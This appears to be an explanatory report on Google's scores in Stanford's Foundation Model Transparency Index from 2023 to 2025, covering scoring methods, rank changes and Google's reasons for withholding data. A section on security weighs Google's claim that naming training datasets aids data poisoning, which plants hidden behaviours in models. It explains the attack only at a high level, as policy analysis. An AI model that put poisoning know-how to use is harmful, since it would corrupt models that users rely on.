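# Google's scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023–2025

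## What is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and how does it award points?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini are examples. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) lead the index, with colleagues at other universities. They score each company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Google appears in all three editions.

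| Edition | Google's flagship model | Google's score | Average score | Top score | Companies scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 37 | 54 | 10 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 47 | 58 | 85 | 14 |
| 9 December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 40.69 | 95 | 13 |

The exact dates come from two Stanford HAI announcements, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). HAI is the Institute for Human-Centered AI, which houses CRFM. The average of 40.69 comes from the results in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). The team rounds it to 41 on the edition's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No later edition had appeared by early December 2026.

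The team has members at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and the MIT Media Lab, and the lead author of the 2025 paper is at UC Berkeley. A board of five outside academics and practitioners, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, advises the team on design and presentation.

The project began because its creators worried that AI companies were becoming more secretive as their products spread. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset. They feared a repeat of social media, where companies had long kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data. In response, they borrowed the composite index from the social sciences. Such an index, like the United Nations' Human Development Index, combines many small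 measurements into one number that people can track over time.

That number measures how much a company discloses, not how safe or good its model is. For example, a company earns the 2025 point for risk evaluation by publishing precise test results for most of the risks it has listed, whatever those results are. A company that publishes alarming results could therefore earn the point, while one with a safer model but no published figures would not. The team describes the project in its code repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, as a composite index rather than a task benchmark.

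Transparency also differs from openness, which Wan and colleagues define as public access to at least a model's weights, the numerical values set during training. A developer earns one of the index's 100 points for releasing the weights.

### What the indicators cover

The indicators fall into three groups, ranging from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it. The group sizes changed slightly in 2025.

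| Group | Indicators, 2023 and 2024 | Indicators, 2025 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | 34 | Training data, the people who label or write it, computing power, energy use, training methods |
| Model | 33 | 30 | Size and architecture, access, capabilities, risks, safety measures; from 2025 also release |
| Downstream | 35 | 36 | Usage policies, user data, effects on society; from 2025 also monitoring after release and accountability |

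Some subjects changed groups in 2025. Terms of use and the change log, for example, counted as downstream indicators in the first two editions and as model indicators in the third. A company's subtotal for a group can therefore change between 2024 and 2025 even if it publishes the same information.

Each indicator has a name, a one-line definition and notes on what would satisfy it. In 2025 the team also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. The notes matter most in practice because they set how precise a company's answer must be. For example, the 2025 rules require training compute to one significant figure and a list of the languages in the training data, with a percentage for each.

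Every indicator carries the same weight, no matter how hard the information is to obtain or how much a company would prefer to keep it private. In 2025, all 13 companies earned the points for a change log and for terms of use, while only two disclosed the compute used in their final training run. A total of 41 means a company gave 41 sufficient answers, and two companies with the same total may have earned their points on different indicators.

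### From information to score

In 2023 the team gathered everything itself. Its members searched each company's public documents according to a fixed protocol and scored what they found.

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit transparency reports addressing every indicator, instead of relying on their own searches. They gave three reasons: searches can miss things, direct statements from companies leave less room for doubt, and open-ended searching takes researchers a great deal of work. They contacted 19 companies, and 14, including Google, sent reports.

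This change allowed a company to earn a point for a fact it first published in its report. All 14 companies did so, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to the edition's website, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The 2023 and 2024 scores are based on the same 100 indicators, but the 2024 scores also reflect how willing each company was to complete the report.

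Companies cooperated less in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the team contacted 23 companies and only seven sent reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports itself for six others that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it returned to searching public sources, this time with help from an AI agent, and researchers reviewed everything the agent retrieved.

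On average, the six compiled reports scored about half as much as the seven that companies wrote. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies can disclose things that outsiders can't find, but they add that companies that decline to report may also be more secretive. Google had the advantage of writing its own report in both 2024 and 2025.

Once the information is collected, two members of the team score each indicator independently. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies and 100 indicators, which required 1,300 decisions. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. Companies averaged about 31 points before they responded to their scores, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree roughly 57% of the time. The scorers disagreed on 138 decisions, or about 11 per company, and settled each by discussion.

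The team then sends each company its provisional scores, with a reason for each, and the company can contest them. In 2023, all ten companies replied and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025, companies had a week to send a first reply, and many then had long email exchanges and video meetings with the team. They clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators.

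These exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.71 points between the provisional and final versions, and AI21 Labs gained 19. By comparison, Google's highest and lowest scores across the three editions are only seven points apart. A difference of a few points may reflect the effort a company puts into its replies as much as any change in its disclosure policy.

After the response period, the team finalizes the scores, sends the report to the company for a last check and publishes it. For each indicator, the published report gives the company's answer, the score, the scorers' reason and the scoring rule.

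### A point that Google missed, and points for having nothing to report

The scorers apply the notes strictly. For example, to earn the 2025 point for compute hardware, a company must disclose the type and number of chips that trained its model, with the number given to one significant figure. Under an explicit rule in the notes, a company that names the hardware but not the amount doesn't get the point.

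In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it trained Gemini 2.5 on its own TPUv5p chips, using "multiple" pods of 8,960 chips each across several data centres. The total could therefore be 17,920 chips (two pods) or 89,600 (ten pods), for example. The scorers gave no point because Google had not disclosed the specific number of chips, and the index has no half points for partial answers.

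On other indicators, a company can score by reporting that it has nothing to disclose. One 2025 indicator covers bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. A company earns the point if it either documents a bug bounty for its AI model or states that it has none. The same rule applies to free or subsidised model access for outside researchers and to contracts with parties who evaluate a model's risks, where a clear statement that the company has none is enough.

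On some indicators, a company can also earn the point by saying that it lacks the information. Google earned the point for naming the top external products that use Gemini 2.5 by stating that it did not have access to such metrics. On several of the environmental indicators, a company that rents its computing power can earn the point by explaining which figures its supplier has not provided.

These rules fit the index's purpose, because it is useful for readers to know that a company has no bug bounty. They also mean that a point is not evidence of good practice. A company that openly declines to disclose something earns no point.

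### How the 2025 edition changed the questions

The first two editions use the same 100 indicators. For the third, in 2025, the team replaced or revised most of them, with review by its advisory board and outside AI researchers. Of the 2025 indicators, 55 are new, 36 were made by rewording, splitting or merging older ones, and nine are unchanged.

Merging indicators could lower a company's score. In 2023 and 2024, a model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture were five separate indicators. In 2025 they became one, and a company must disclose all five facts to earn the point. A company that disclosed all of them except its model's size would have earned four points under the old rules but would earn none under the new ones.

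Wan and colleagues also made several rules stricter because companies had been earning points for answers of little use. Under the old wording, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", even though a phrase like "text generation" told readers almost nothing. A company must now list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it must now release open-source code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce its results, though these need not be the ones it uses internally.

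Some of the changes made points easier to win. The old indicators covered every source of training data, but many of the new ones cover only the five largest, and the team was lenient about how companies ranked them. The team also made an allowance for companies that depend on a supplier for information, partly as a result of talking to the companies.

Many of the new indicators cover subjects that had become more prominent since 2023, such as training data generated by other AI models and the protocols that let AI agents use outside tools. Others concern the company more than the model, covering its organisation chart, whistleblower protections and commitments to governments.

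All this limits what anyone can conclude from the fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69. Wan and colleagues list changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and models among the possible causes, along with real changes in what companies disclose. Google's move from 47 to 41 calls for the same caution because the two scores come from largely different tests. The six-point difference does not measure how many facts Google stopped publishing.

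### The team's ties to Google

Kevin Klyman, a lead author of all three papers, took a job at Google in October 2025, about two months before the third edition came out. Wan and colleagues state that all the 2025 scores were final before he started, that he had no part in the project afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Bommasani is also a lead author, so the review was internal. The paper's timeline is compatible with the scores being final before Klyman started but does not confirm it, because the last stage, from September to December 2025, includes final scores, checks by the companies, writing and release.

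CRFM and HAI also have partnerships with Google, Shayne Longpre interned there in 2022 and 2024, and Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher there more than a decade ago. The team discloses all of these links and states that the institutional partnerships did not affect its methods or results. Readers can partly check this by comparing each of Google's published answers with the rule and the scorers' reason.

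## Why did Google's score rise from 40 in 2023 to 47 in 2024?

Google gained 16 points and lost nine. Both editions used the same 100 indicators, so PaLM 2's 2023 results can be compared directly with Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 2024 results on each indicator. Most of the gains are based on documents that Google had already published when it reported to the index, chiefly its technical report on Gemini 1.0. New disclosures account for at most three points of the seven-point rise. Google lost both of its 2023 points for training data.

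| Group | PaLM 2, 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (32 indicators) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Model (33) | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Downstream (35) | 19 | 23 | +4 |
| Total (100) | 40 | 47 | +7 |

The upstream total stayed at six. Google lost two points on training data but gained two on other upstream subjects, where its total rose from four to six.

Altogether, Google's result changed on 25 of the 100 indicators in seven months. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that Google and Anthropic differed on only 20 indicators. PaLM 2's results were therefore closer to those of Anthropic's Claude 2 than to those of Google's next flagship model.

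### Where PaLM 2 earned its 40 points

The 2023 paper gives PaLM 2's result on every indicator. The table lists the points it earned, by subject.

| Subject | Points | What PaLM 2 earned them for |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | **6 of 32** | |
| Training data | 2 of 10 | Data curation, data augmentation |
| Data labour | 0 of 7 | – |
| Access to the data | 0 of 2 | – |
| Compute | 1 of 7 | Owner of the hardware |
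| Methods | 3 of 4 | Training stages, core software frameworks, other dependencies |
| Privacy and copyright measures for data | 0 of 2 | – |
| **Model** | **15 of 33** | |
| Model basics | 4 of 6 | Input types, output types, architecture, central documentation |
| Model access | 1 of 3 | Black-box access (outsiders can query the model but not inspect it) |
| Capabilities | 4 of 5 | Description, demonstration, evaluation, reproducible evaluation |
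| Limitations | 2 of 3 | Description, third-party evaluation |
| Risks | 2 of 7 | Evaluation of unintentional harm, reproducible evaluation of it |
| Safety measures | 2 of 5 | Description, evaluation |
| Trustworthiness | 0 of 2 | – |
| Speed and compute in use | 0 of 2 | – |
| **Downstream** | **19 of 35** | |
| Distribution | 5 of 7 | Release process, distribution channels, products and services, licence, terms of service |
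| Usage policy | 3 of 5 | Permitted users, permitted uses, justification for enforcement action |
| Model behaviour policy | 0 of 3 | – |
| User interface | 2 of 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, usage disclaimers |
| User data protection | 2 of 3 | Data protection policy, permitted uses of user data |
| Model updates | 3 of 3 | Versioning, change log, deprecation policy |
| Feedback | 1 of 3 | Feedback mechanism |
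| Impact | 1 of 7 | Monitoring mechanism |
| Documentation for developers | 2 of 2 | Central documentation, guidance on responsible use |

PaLM 2 scored best on information that companies routinely publish about commercial software. It earned all seven points for the user interface, model updates and documentation for developers, but only three of the 26 points for training data, data labour, compute and access to the data.

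Google did not earn the point for describing its model's risks, a point that six of the ten companies earned. But Google and Meta were the only two to earn the point for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias or toxic output.

### What changed in 2024

The next table compares ten indicators across the two editions. It covers both lost data points, the three usage policy indicators that changed or involved new information, and several points that the scorers refused to award.

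| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | 1 | 0 | Lost |
| Data augmentation | 1 | 0 | Lost |
| Evaluation of unintentional harm | 1 | 0 | Lost |
| Usage policy enforcement | 0 | 1 | Gained |
| Appeals against enforcement | 0 | 1 | Gained |
| Redress mechanism | 0 | 1 | Gained through a new disclosure |
| Products and services | 1 | 1 | Kept through a new disclosure |
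| Justification for enforcement action | 1 | 1 | Kept through a new disclosure |
| Wages of data workers | 0 | 0 | Refused both times |
| Third-party evaluation of risks | 0 | 0 | Refused both times |

Google kept its points on the other two usage policy indicators, permitted users and permitted uses, for a total of five out of five. No company scored five in 2023, when OpenAI came closest with four.

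*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), the team's first paper on the second edition, reports that Google's score fell by 20 percentage points on data and rose by 40 on usage policy. Data has ten indicators and usage policy has five, so each change amounts to two points. They cancel out in the total, but information about usage policy, such as how to appeal against a suspended account, doesn't replace information about what went into the model.

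Google's score on the model indicators rose from 15 to 18. Google lost at least one point in this group, the one for evaluating unintentional harm, so it must have gained at least four others.

### Training data: from two points to none

The two points Google lost on data concern curation (how a developer selects and cleans its data) and augmentation (what it does to extend or alter the data). In 2023, six of the ten companies earned the curation point and four earned the augmentation point, so these were among the easier data indicators to satisfy.

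Like every other company that year, Google scored zero on four other indicators: who created the data, whether it was copyrighted, how it was licensed and what personal information it contained. In its summary of the 2024 edition, Stanford CRFM reported no real progress across the industry on copyright, licences or personal information. The loss of the curation and augmentation points is more informative about Google, because it had met both indicators with its previous flagship model.

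Google lost these points because its documents on PaLM 2 stopped counting once it reported on Gemini, and it had no equally detailed account of Gemini's data to replace them. The score of zero out of ten means that none of Google's answers met a scoring rule, not that it published nothing about the data.

### The three new disclosures

Google's 2024 transparency report marks three pieces of information as new:

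- **Products that depend on the model.** Google stated that none of its own products depended on the service being scored.
- **Justification for enforcement action.** This indicator covers whether a company explains itself to users when it acts against them for breaking its rules.
- **Redress.** This one covers how people can seek a remedy for harm. No company had earned the point in 2023.

The other 44 of Google's 47 points came from information that was already public. The average company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. Wan and colleagues later wrote that the 2024 edition affected companies' disclosures more directly than the first edition had, but its effect on Google's was small.

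All three of Google's new disclosures were also about downstream subjects. At least four other companies revealed something new in their reports about compute, energy use or synthetic training data. These are upstream subjects, on which far less was public.

### Three points that the scorers refused

Google gave relevant information on several indicators but scored no points on them. For example, on the wages of people who label or write training data, it pointed to a pledge to pay a "local living wage". It gave no figures, and a living wage varies by place, so readers couldn't tell what any worker had received.

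Google lost the point that PaLM 2 had earned for unintentional harm. It reported results from two tests of bias and toxicity, but the scorers found them too imprecise. Google also got no point for third-party evaluation of risks, because the results of the evaluation were not public, though its existence was.

In each case the scorers wanted a figure or a result, but Google gave a commitment or a general description. Google met the rule on dependent products more easily because it answered "none", which is a complete answer.

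### Was Google scored on a model or on a service?

The team's code repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, lists GPT-4, Llama 2 and "Gemini 1.0 Ultra API" as examples of flagship models in the 2024 edition. The first two are models, but the third is a service that business customers use to send requests to a model. Companies chose their own flagship in 2024, which *v1.1* lists as a limitation.

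In 2023, the team scored Google on PaLM 2 and treated the PaLM API separately, as the distribution channel for the downstream indicators. Google earned the point for products and services because the public could find out which products used PaLM 2. In 2024, it kept the point by saying that none of its products depended on the API scored that year.

That answer is hard to reconcile with another part of the report, where Google lists the Gemini app as a distribution channel. If the model is being scored, "none" is wrong, because the app is a Google product that depends on the model. If the enterprise service is being scored, "none" may be right, because Google's app need not use the service it sells to businesses, but then the app is not one of the service's distribution channels. Google used the narrow meaning, the service, when it answered "none" and the broad meaning, the model, when it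 listed the app as a channel.

Only one point clearly depends on this choice. Without that point, Google's score would still have risen to 46. The choice matters more for interpreting the 23 downstream points, several of which depend on the channel. In 2023, for example, the team judged Meta on Microsoft Azure's terms of service because Azure was the main channel for Llama 2. Google's points for appeals and redress likewise describe an enterprise service, and people using the Gemini app can't assume that the same arrangements apply.

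### Three possible causes of the rise

One cause is that the two scores cover different models with different documents. The 2023 scores reflect what was public by 15 September 2023. Google published the Gemini 1.0 technical report that December, so PaLM 2 could not earn any point that depends on it. The change in documents can also explain lost points, as with training data, where the new documents contained less information than the old ones.

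The new reporting procedure let Google point to evidence that the team had to find for itself in 2023. The two gains on enforcement and appeals show why this cause is hard to separate from the first. Google did not mark either as new, so the information was public before the report. If Google wrote those policies after September 2023, it had become more open, but if they were older and the team had missed them or judged them differently, only the scoring had changed.

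The procedure could also lower a score, because in 2024 the team gave no point for an answer that a company left blank, whereas in 2023 it would have searched for the information itself. Scorers' judgement could also have raised or lowered scores somewhat.

Google's three new disclosures through the report contributed at most three points to its 2024 score. Without them, Google would have scored at least 44, which is still four points more than in 2023. The disclosure on redress added a point. The other two protected points that PaLM 2 had already earned, and Google might have kept those points with other public information.

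The results for other companies fit this explanation. All eight companies that appeared in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points, so the new procedure probably helped most of them. Google revealed much less in its report than the average company did, and its score also rose much less.

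## How did Google compare with other developers, and do its reasons for withholding hold up?

Google ranked fifth of 10 companies in 2023, twelfth of 14 in 2024 and fifth of 13 in 2025. Its rank fell in 2024 even though its score rose by seven points, and recovered in 2025 even though its score dropped by six. In 2025 Google also gave reasons for withholding some information, the strongest of which is protecting trade secrets. Its security argument fits some of the withheld information much better than the rest, and its argument about measuring energy doesn't justify withholding every figure.

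| Edition | Google's rank | Google's score | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5th of 10 | 40 | 37 | +3 |
| 2024 | 12th of 14 | 47 | 58 | −11 |
| 2025 | 5th of 13 | 41 | 41 | 0 |

In 2025, only IBM (95), Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66) and Anthropic (46) had higher final scores than Google. Wan and colleagues list Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28 in one passage, but at 46 and 31 elsewhere. Only the second pair produces the published average of 40.69.

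### Why the rank moved against the score

Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Stability AI, the four developers that had been ahead of Google, stayed ahead in 2024. Anthropic and AI21 Labs overtook it, and AI21 Labs gained 50 points in seven months, according to Stanford CRFM. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* ranks five of the six developers that joined the index that year above Google. Only Amazon and Adept ranked below Google overall.

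Google's ranking recovered in 2025 because of changes among the 11 developers that had been ahead of it. Four were no longer in the index: the group behind the StarCoder model, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Stability AI. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI fell below Google, and the remaining four still outscored it.

Google scored near the average in 2023 and level with it in 2025, but the two results aren't equivalent because high scores from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raised the 2025 average. The other ten companies averaged about 30, and the median score was 35, six points below Google's.

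The next table gives the nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025. The first six appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | +1 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | −23 |
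| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | −13 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | – |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | – |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | – |

Among the six long-standing companies, Google went from third to fifth and back to third. Its total score changed least over the whole period. Meta and OpenAI led this group in 2023 and were at the bottom in 2025.

Google's six-point fall in 2025 was typical of the nine companies, all of which faced the same new indicators. The median change was a six-point fall, and the average was a fall of 6.1 points. This comparison can't separate the effect of stricter rules from a real loss of openness.

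Stanford CRFM (2025) shows that Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports in 2024, did not do so in 2025. This may also have lowered their scores. Anthropic still discussed its scores with the team at length and lost only five points. Mistral also replaced an open-weight flagship model with a closed one, and it lost 37. Google wrote its own report in both years, so a missing report can't explain its lower score.

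### The companies that Google resembles

Five of the scored companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced models. In 2025 they all ranked in the middle, between fourth and ninth, with scores from 31 to 46. On average they disclosed less than other companies about how they build models and slightly more about how people may use them.

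Google's results were most like Amazon's. The two companies had the same result on 82 of the 100 indicators, compared with about 52 expected by chance given their total scores. Of the other 18 indicators, Google earned the point on ten and Amazon on eight.

Wan and colleagues also found higher scores among two groups to which Google doesn't belong:

- **Developers of open-weight models.** The five companies whose flagship model anyone can download averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight others. But only IBM and AI21 Labs scored highly. Google outscored the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.
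- **Companies that sell mainly to businesses.** The four in this group averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers, including Google, averaged 30, and only Anthropic scored higher than Google among them.

IBM and AI21 Labs belong to both groups, and 13 companies are too few to show which characteristic matters more. Amazon is classified as business-focused but scored only 39.

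The team attributes the pattern of scores to incentives. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask for details that an ordinary chatbot user would not. The team suggests that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. This is a conjecture based on the scores, not on evidence about how the companies made their decisions. It fits Google's position well but Meta's less well, since Meta let its score fall by almost half. The team knows of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

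### Google's reasons, and IBM as a test

Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 companies acknowledged or justified some gaps they had not previously mentioned. Google acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 30 indicators, and it gave subject-specific reasons for some of them. Anthropic's report uses one general sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators.

In the report that Stanford CRFM published, Google's main reasons for withholding information apply to 12 of the 59 points it missed. It cited data poisoning and privacy attacks on five indicators, trade secrets on three, the lack of a standard method for environmental measurements on three, and the confidentiality of its development costs on one. With all 12 points, Google would have scored 53, still 13 points behind AI21 Labs. On several other indicators, including the amount of training data and the training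 time, it wrote only that it does not disclose the information.

Comparing Google with IBM tests these reasons most broadly, because IBM earned every point that Google did and 54 more. The table compares some of Google's answers with IBM's, as given in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

| Information | Google, Gemini 2.5 | IBM, Granite 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest public datasets | Withheld for security | FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, IBM's own web crawl, StarCoder data, GitHub Clean |
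| Sources of licensed data | Withheld, no reason given | OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE, Scale |
| Amount of training data | Withheld, no reason given | 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Compute for the final training run | Withheld as a trade secret | 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Energy for the final training run | Withheld for lack of a standard method | 757 megawatt-hours |
| Cost of building the model | Withheld as confidential | $10 million |

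IBM had less to lose by answering. Its compute, energy and cost figures describe a model with eight billion parameters, or weights, trained on 768 chips, while Google used at least 17,920 chips for Gemini 2.5. The weights of IBM's model are public, so anyone can already inspect its size and design. IBM also earned five points on training data by stating that it used no customer data and acquired no new data from human workers. Google can't give the same answer, because it uses human feedback in training and tells users when their data may train its models.

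IBM's figures also have flaws. They are for Granite 3.0, but the team scored IBM on Granite 3.3. IBM reports 120 days of training and 832,102 chip-hours, but 768 chips running for 120 days would add up to about 2.2 million. The chips may not all have run the whole time, but IBM doesn't explain the difference. A company earns a point for publishing a sufficiently precise answer, whether or not anyone has audited it.

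### Data poisoning and privacy attacks

Google argued that detailed reporting "provides a roadmap for attackers", and cited research on how knowing the training data helps them alter it. In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping the model will learn an error or a hidden behaviour. Privacy attacks try to recover personal information from the training data.

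The risk is plausible. An attacker who knows that a developer relies on a particular public dataset knows where to plant poisoned data. Data planted after Gemini 2.5 finished training could not affect that model, but it could affect a later one trained on the same sources. A privacy attack can target a finished model, and knowing the sources may help an attacker guess what the model has memorised.

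The argument is most convincing for the indicator on replicating the data, which requires a full list of public sources and where to obtain them. It is less convincing for the indicator on the five largest public datasets. Google had already disclosed that it trains on public web pages and code, and it earned a point for naming its web crawler, so attackers know that material on the open web may reach its models. Naming five datasets would help them narrow their search but would not reveal a new way to reach the models.

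The argument is weaker still for the indicator on outside access, which a company can satisfy by naming one independent organisation with direct access to its data. IBM named Schellman, which had access for an audit, and doing so revealed nothing about the contents of the data. Google gave no security reason for withholding the share of each language in its data, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use such a figure.

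IBM went much further than a list of five, publishing links to its public datasets and describing its filters, including some of the thresholds for rejecting text. This shows that a commercial developer was willing to accept the risk, but the risk may still be substantial. Google reported more than 400 million monthly users for the Gemini app, which makes its models a more attractive target than IBM's.

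Google also lists data sanitisation, access controls and integrity checks among its measures against poisoning. Secrecy may add some protection, but Google doesn't say in its answers how much.

The EU AI Act may settle part of the matter, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data even if they have security concerns about releasing a full list. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores in later editions, and they designed the 2025 data indicators to match the EU's template.

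### Trade secrets

Google wrote that the amount of compute (in FLOPs), combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

The arithmetic supports the first part. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For IBM's model, 6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, within 2% of the figure that IBM reported. A competitor who knows any two of the three quantities can therefore estimate the third. Gemini 2.5 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the same calculation would give the number in use, not the total.

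But Google withheld all three quantities. It could have published only the compute, to the one significant figure that the index requires, and competitors could not have worked out the model's size or the amount of data from that figure alone. They would still have learned roughly how much computing Google was willing to use for one model, which is commercially valuable. Google's reason therefore justifies withholding some of these figures, but is weaker as a reason for withholding all of them.

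Google raised a different objection to disclosing the compute for the whole project, including experiments. It called the total an "increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because models are becoming more efficient. That is a reason not to judge a model by the total, but it doesn't imply that publishing it would do harm. The total would still help readers estimate cost and energy use.

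Writer is a useful second comparison because, like Google, it keeps its weights private. It earned all nine points for compute and put the cost of its model at $7–8 million, so closed weights don't rule out disclosure. But at that cost, Writer had far less investment to protect than a developer of the largest models. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to use the most compute came from the most secretive developers. This could be because trade secrets grow more valuable with scale, or because large developers face too little pressure to disclose.

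### Measuring energy

Google wrote that training energy could not yet be measured precisely and consistently across different AI systems, and that no standard method existed. It was especially concerned about public rankings based on such figures. But the index accepts an estimate to one significant figure, as long as the company describes how it made the estimate, so it doesn't require precision or a standard method.

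IBM estimated its energy use with a simple calculation. It multiplied its 832,102 chip-hours by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 to account for cooling and other data-centre overheads, to get 757 megawatt-hours. From this it estimated 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using the average for US electricity, and 2.1 million litres of water, using a measurement from its own data centre. Google designs its own chips and trained Gemini 2.5 in its own data centres, so it is well placed to make similar estimates.

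Google is right that methods for calculating emissions differ. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of emissions from training Llama 4 based on the electricity grids it used, and zero after accounting for its purchases of clean energy. A ranking that mixed the two methods would be meaningless, but Meta published both figures and labelled them, and Google could have done the same.

In August 2025, Google published a method for estimating the environmental impact of inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The scorers gave no point for the method because the indicators concern training. Google also reported that its data centres and offices used 6.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, but readers can't tell how much of that went into any one model.

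Trade secrecy would have been a better reason for withholding the energy figure. In the sample answer that the index team gave companies, a developer calculates its energy use by dividing its training compute by the efficiency of its chips. A competitor with a good estimate of the efficiency of Google's chips could reverse the calculation to find roughly how much compute Google had used.
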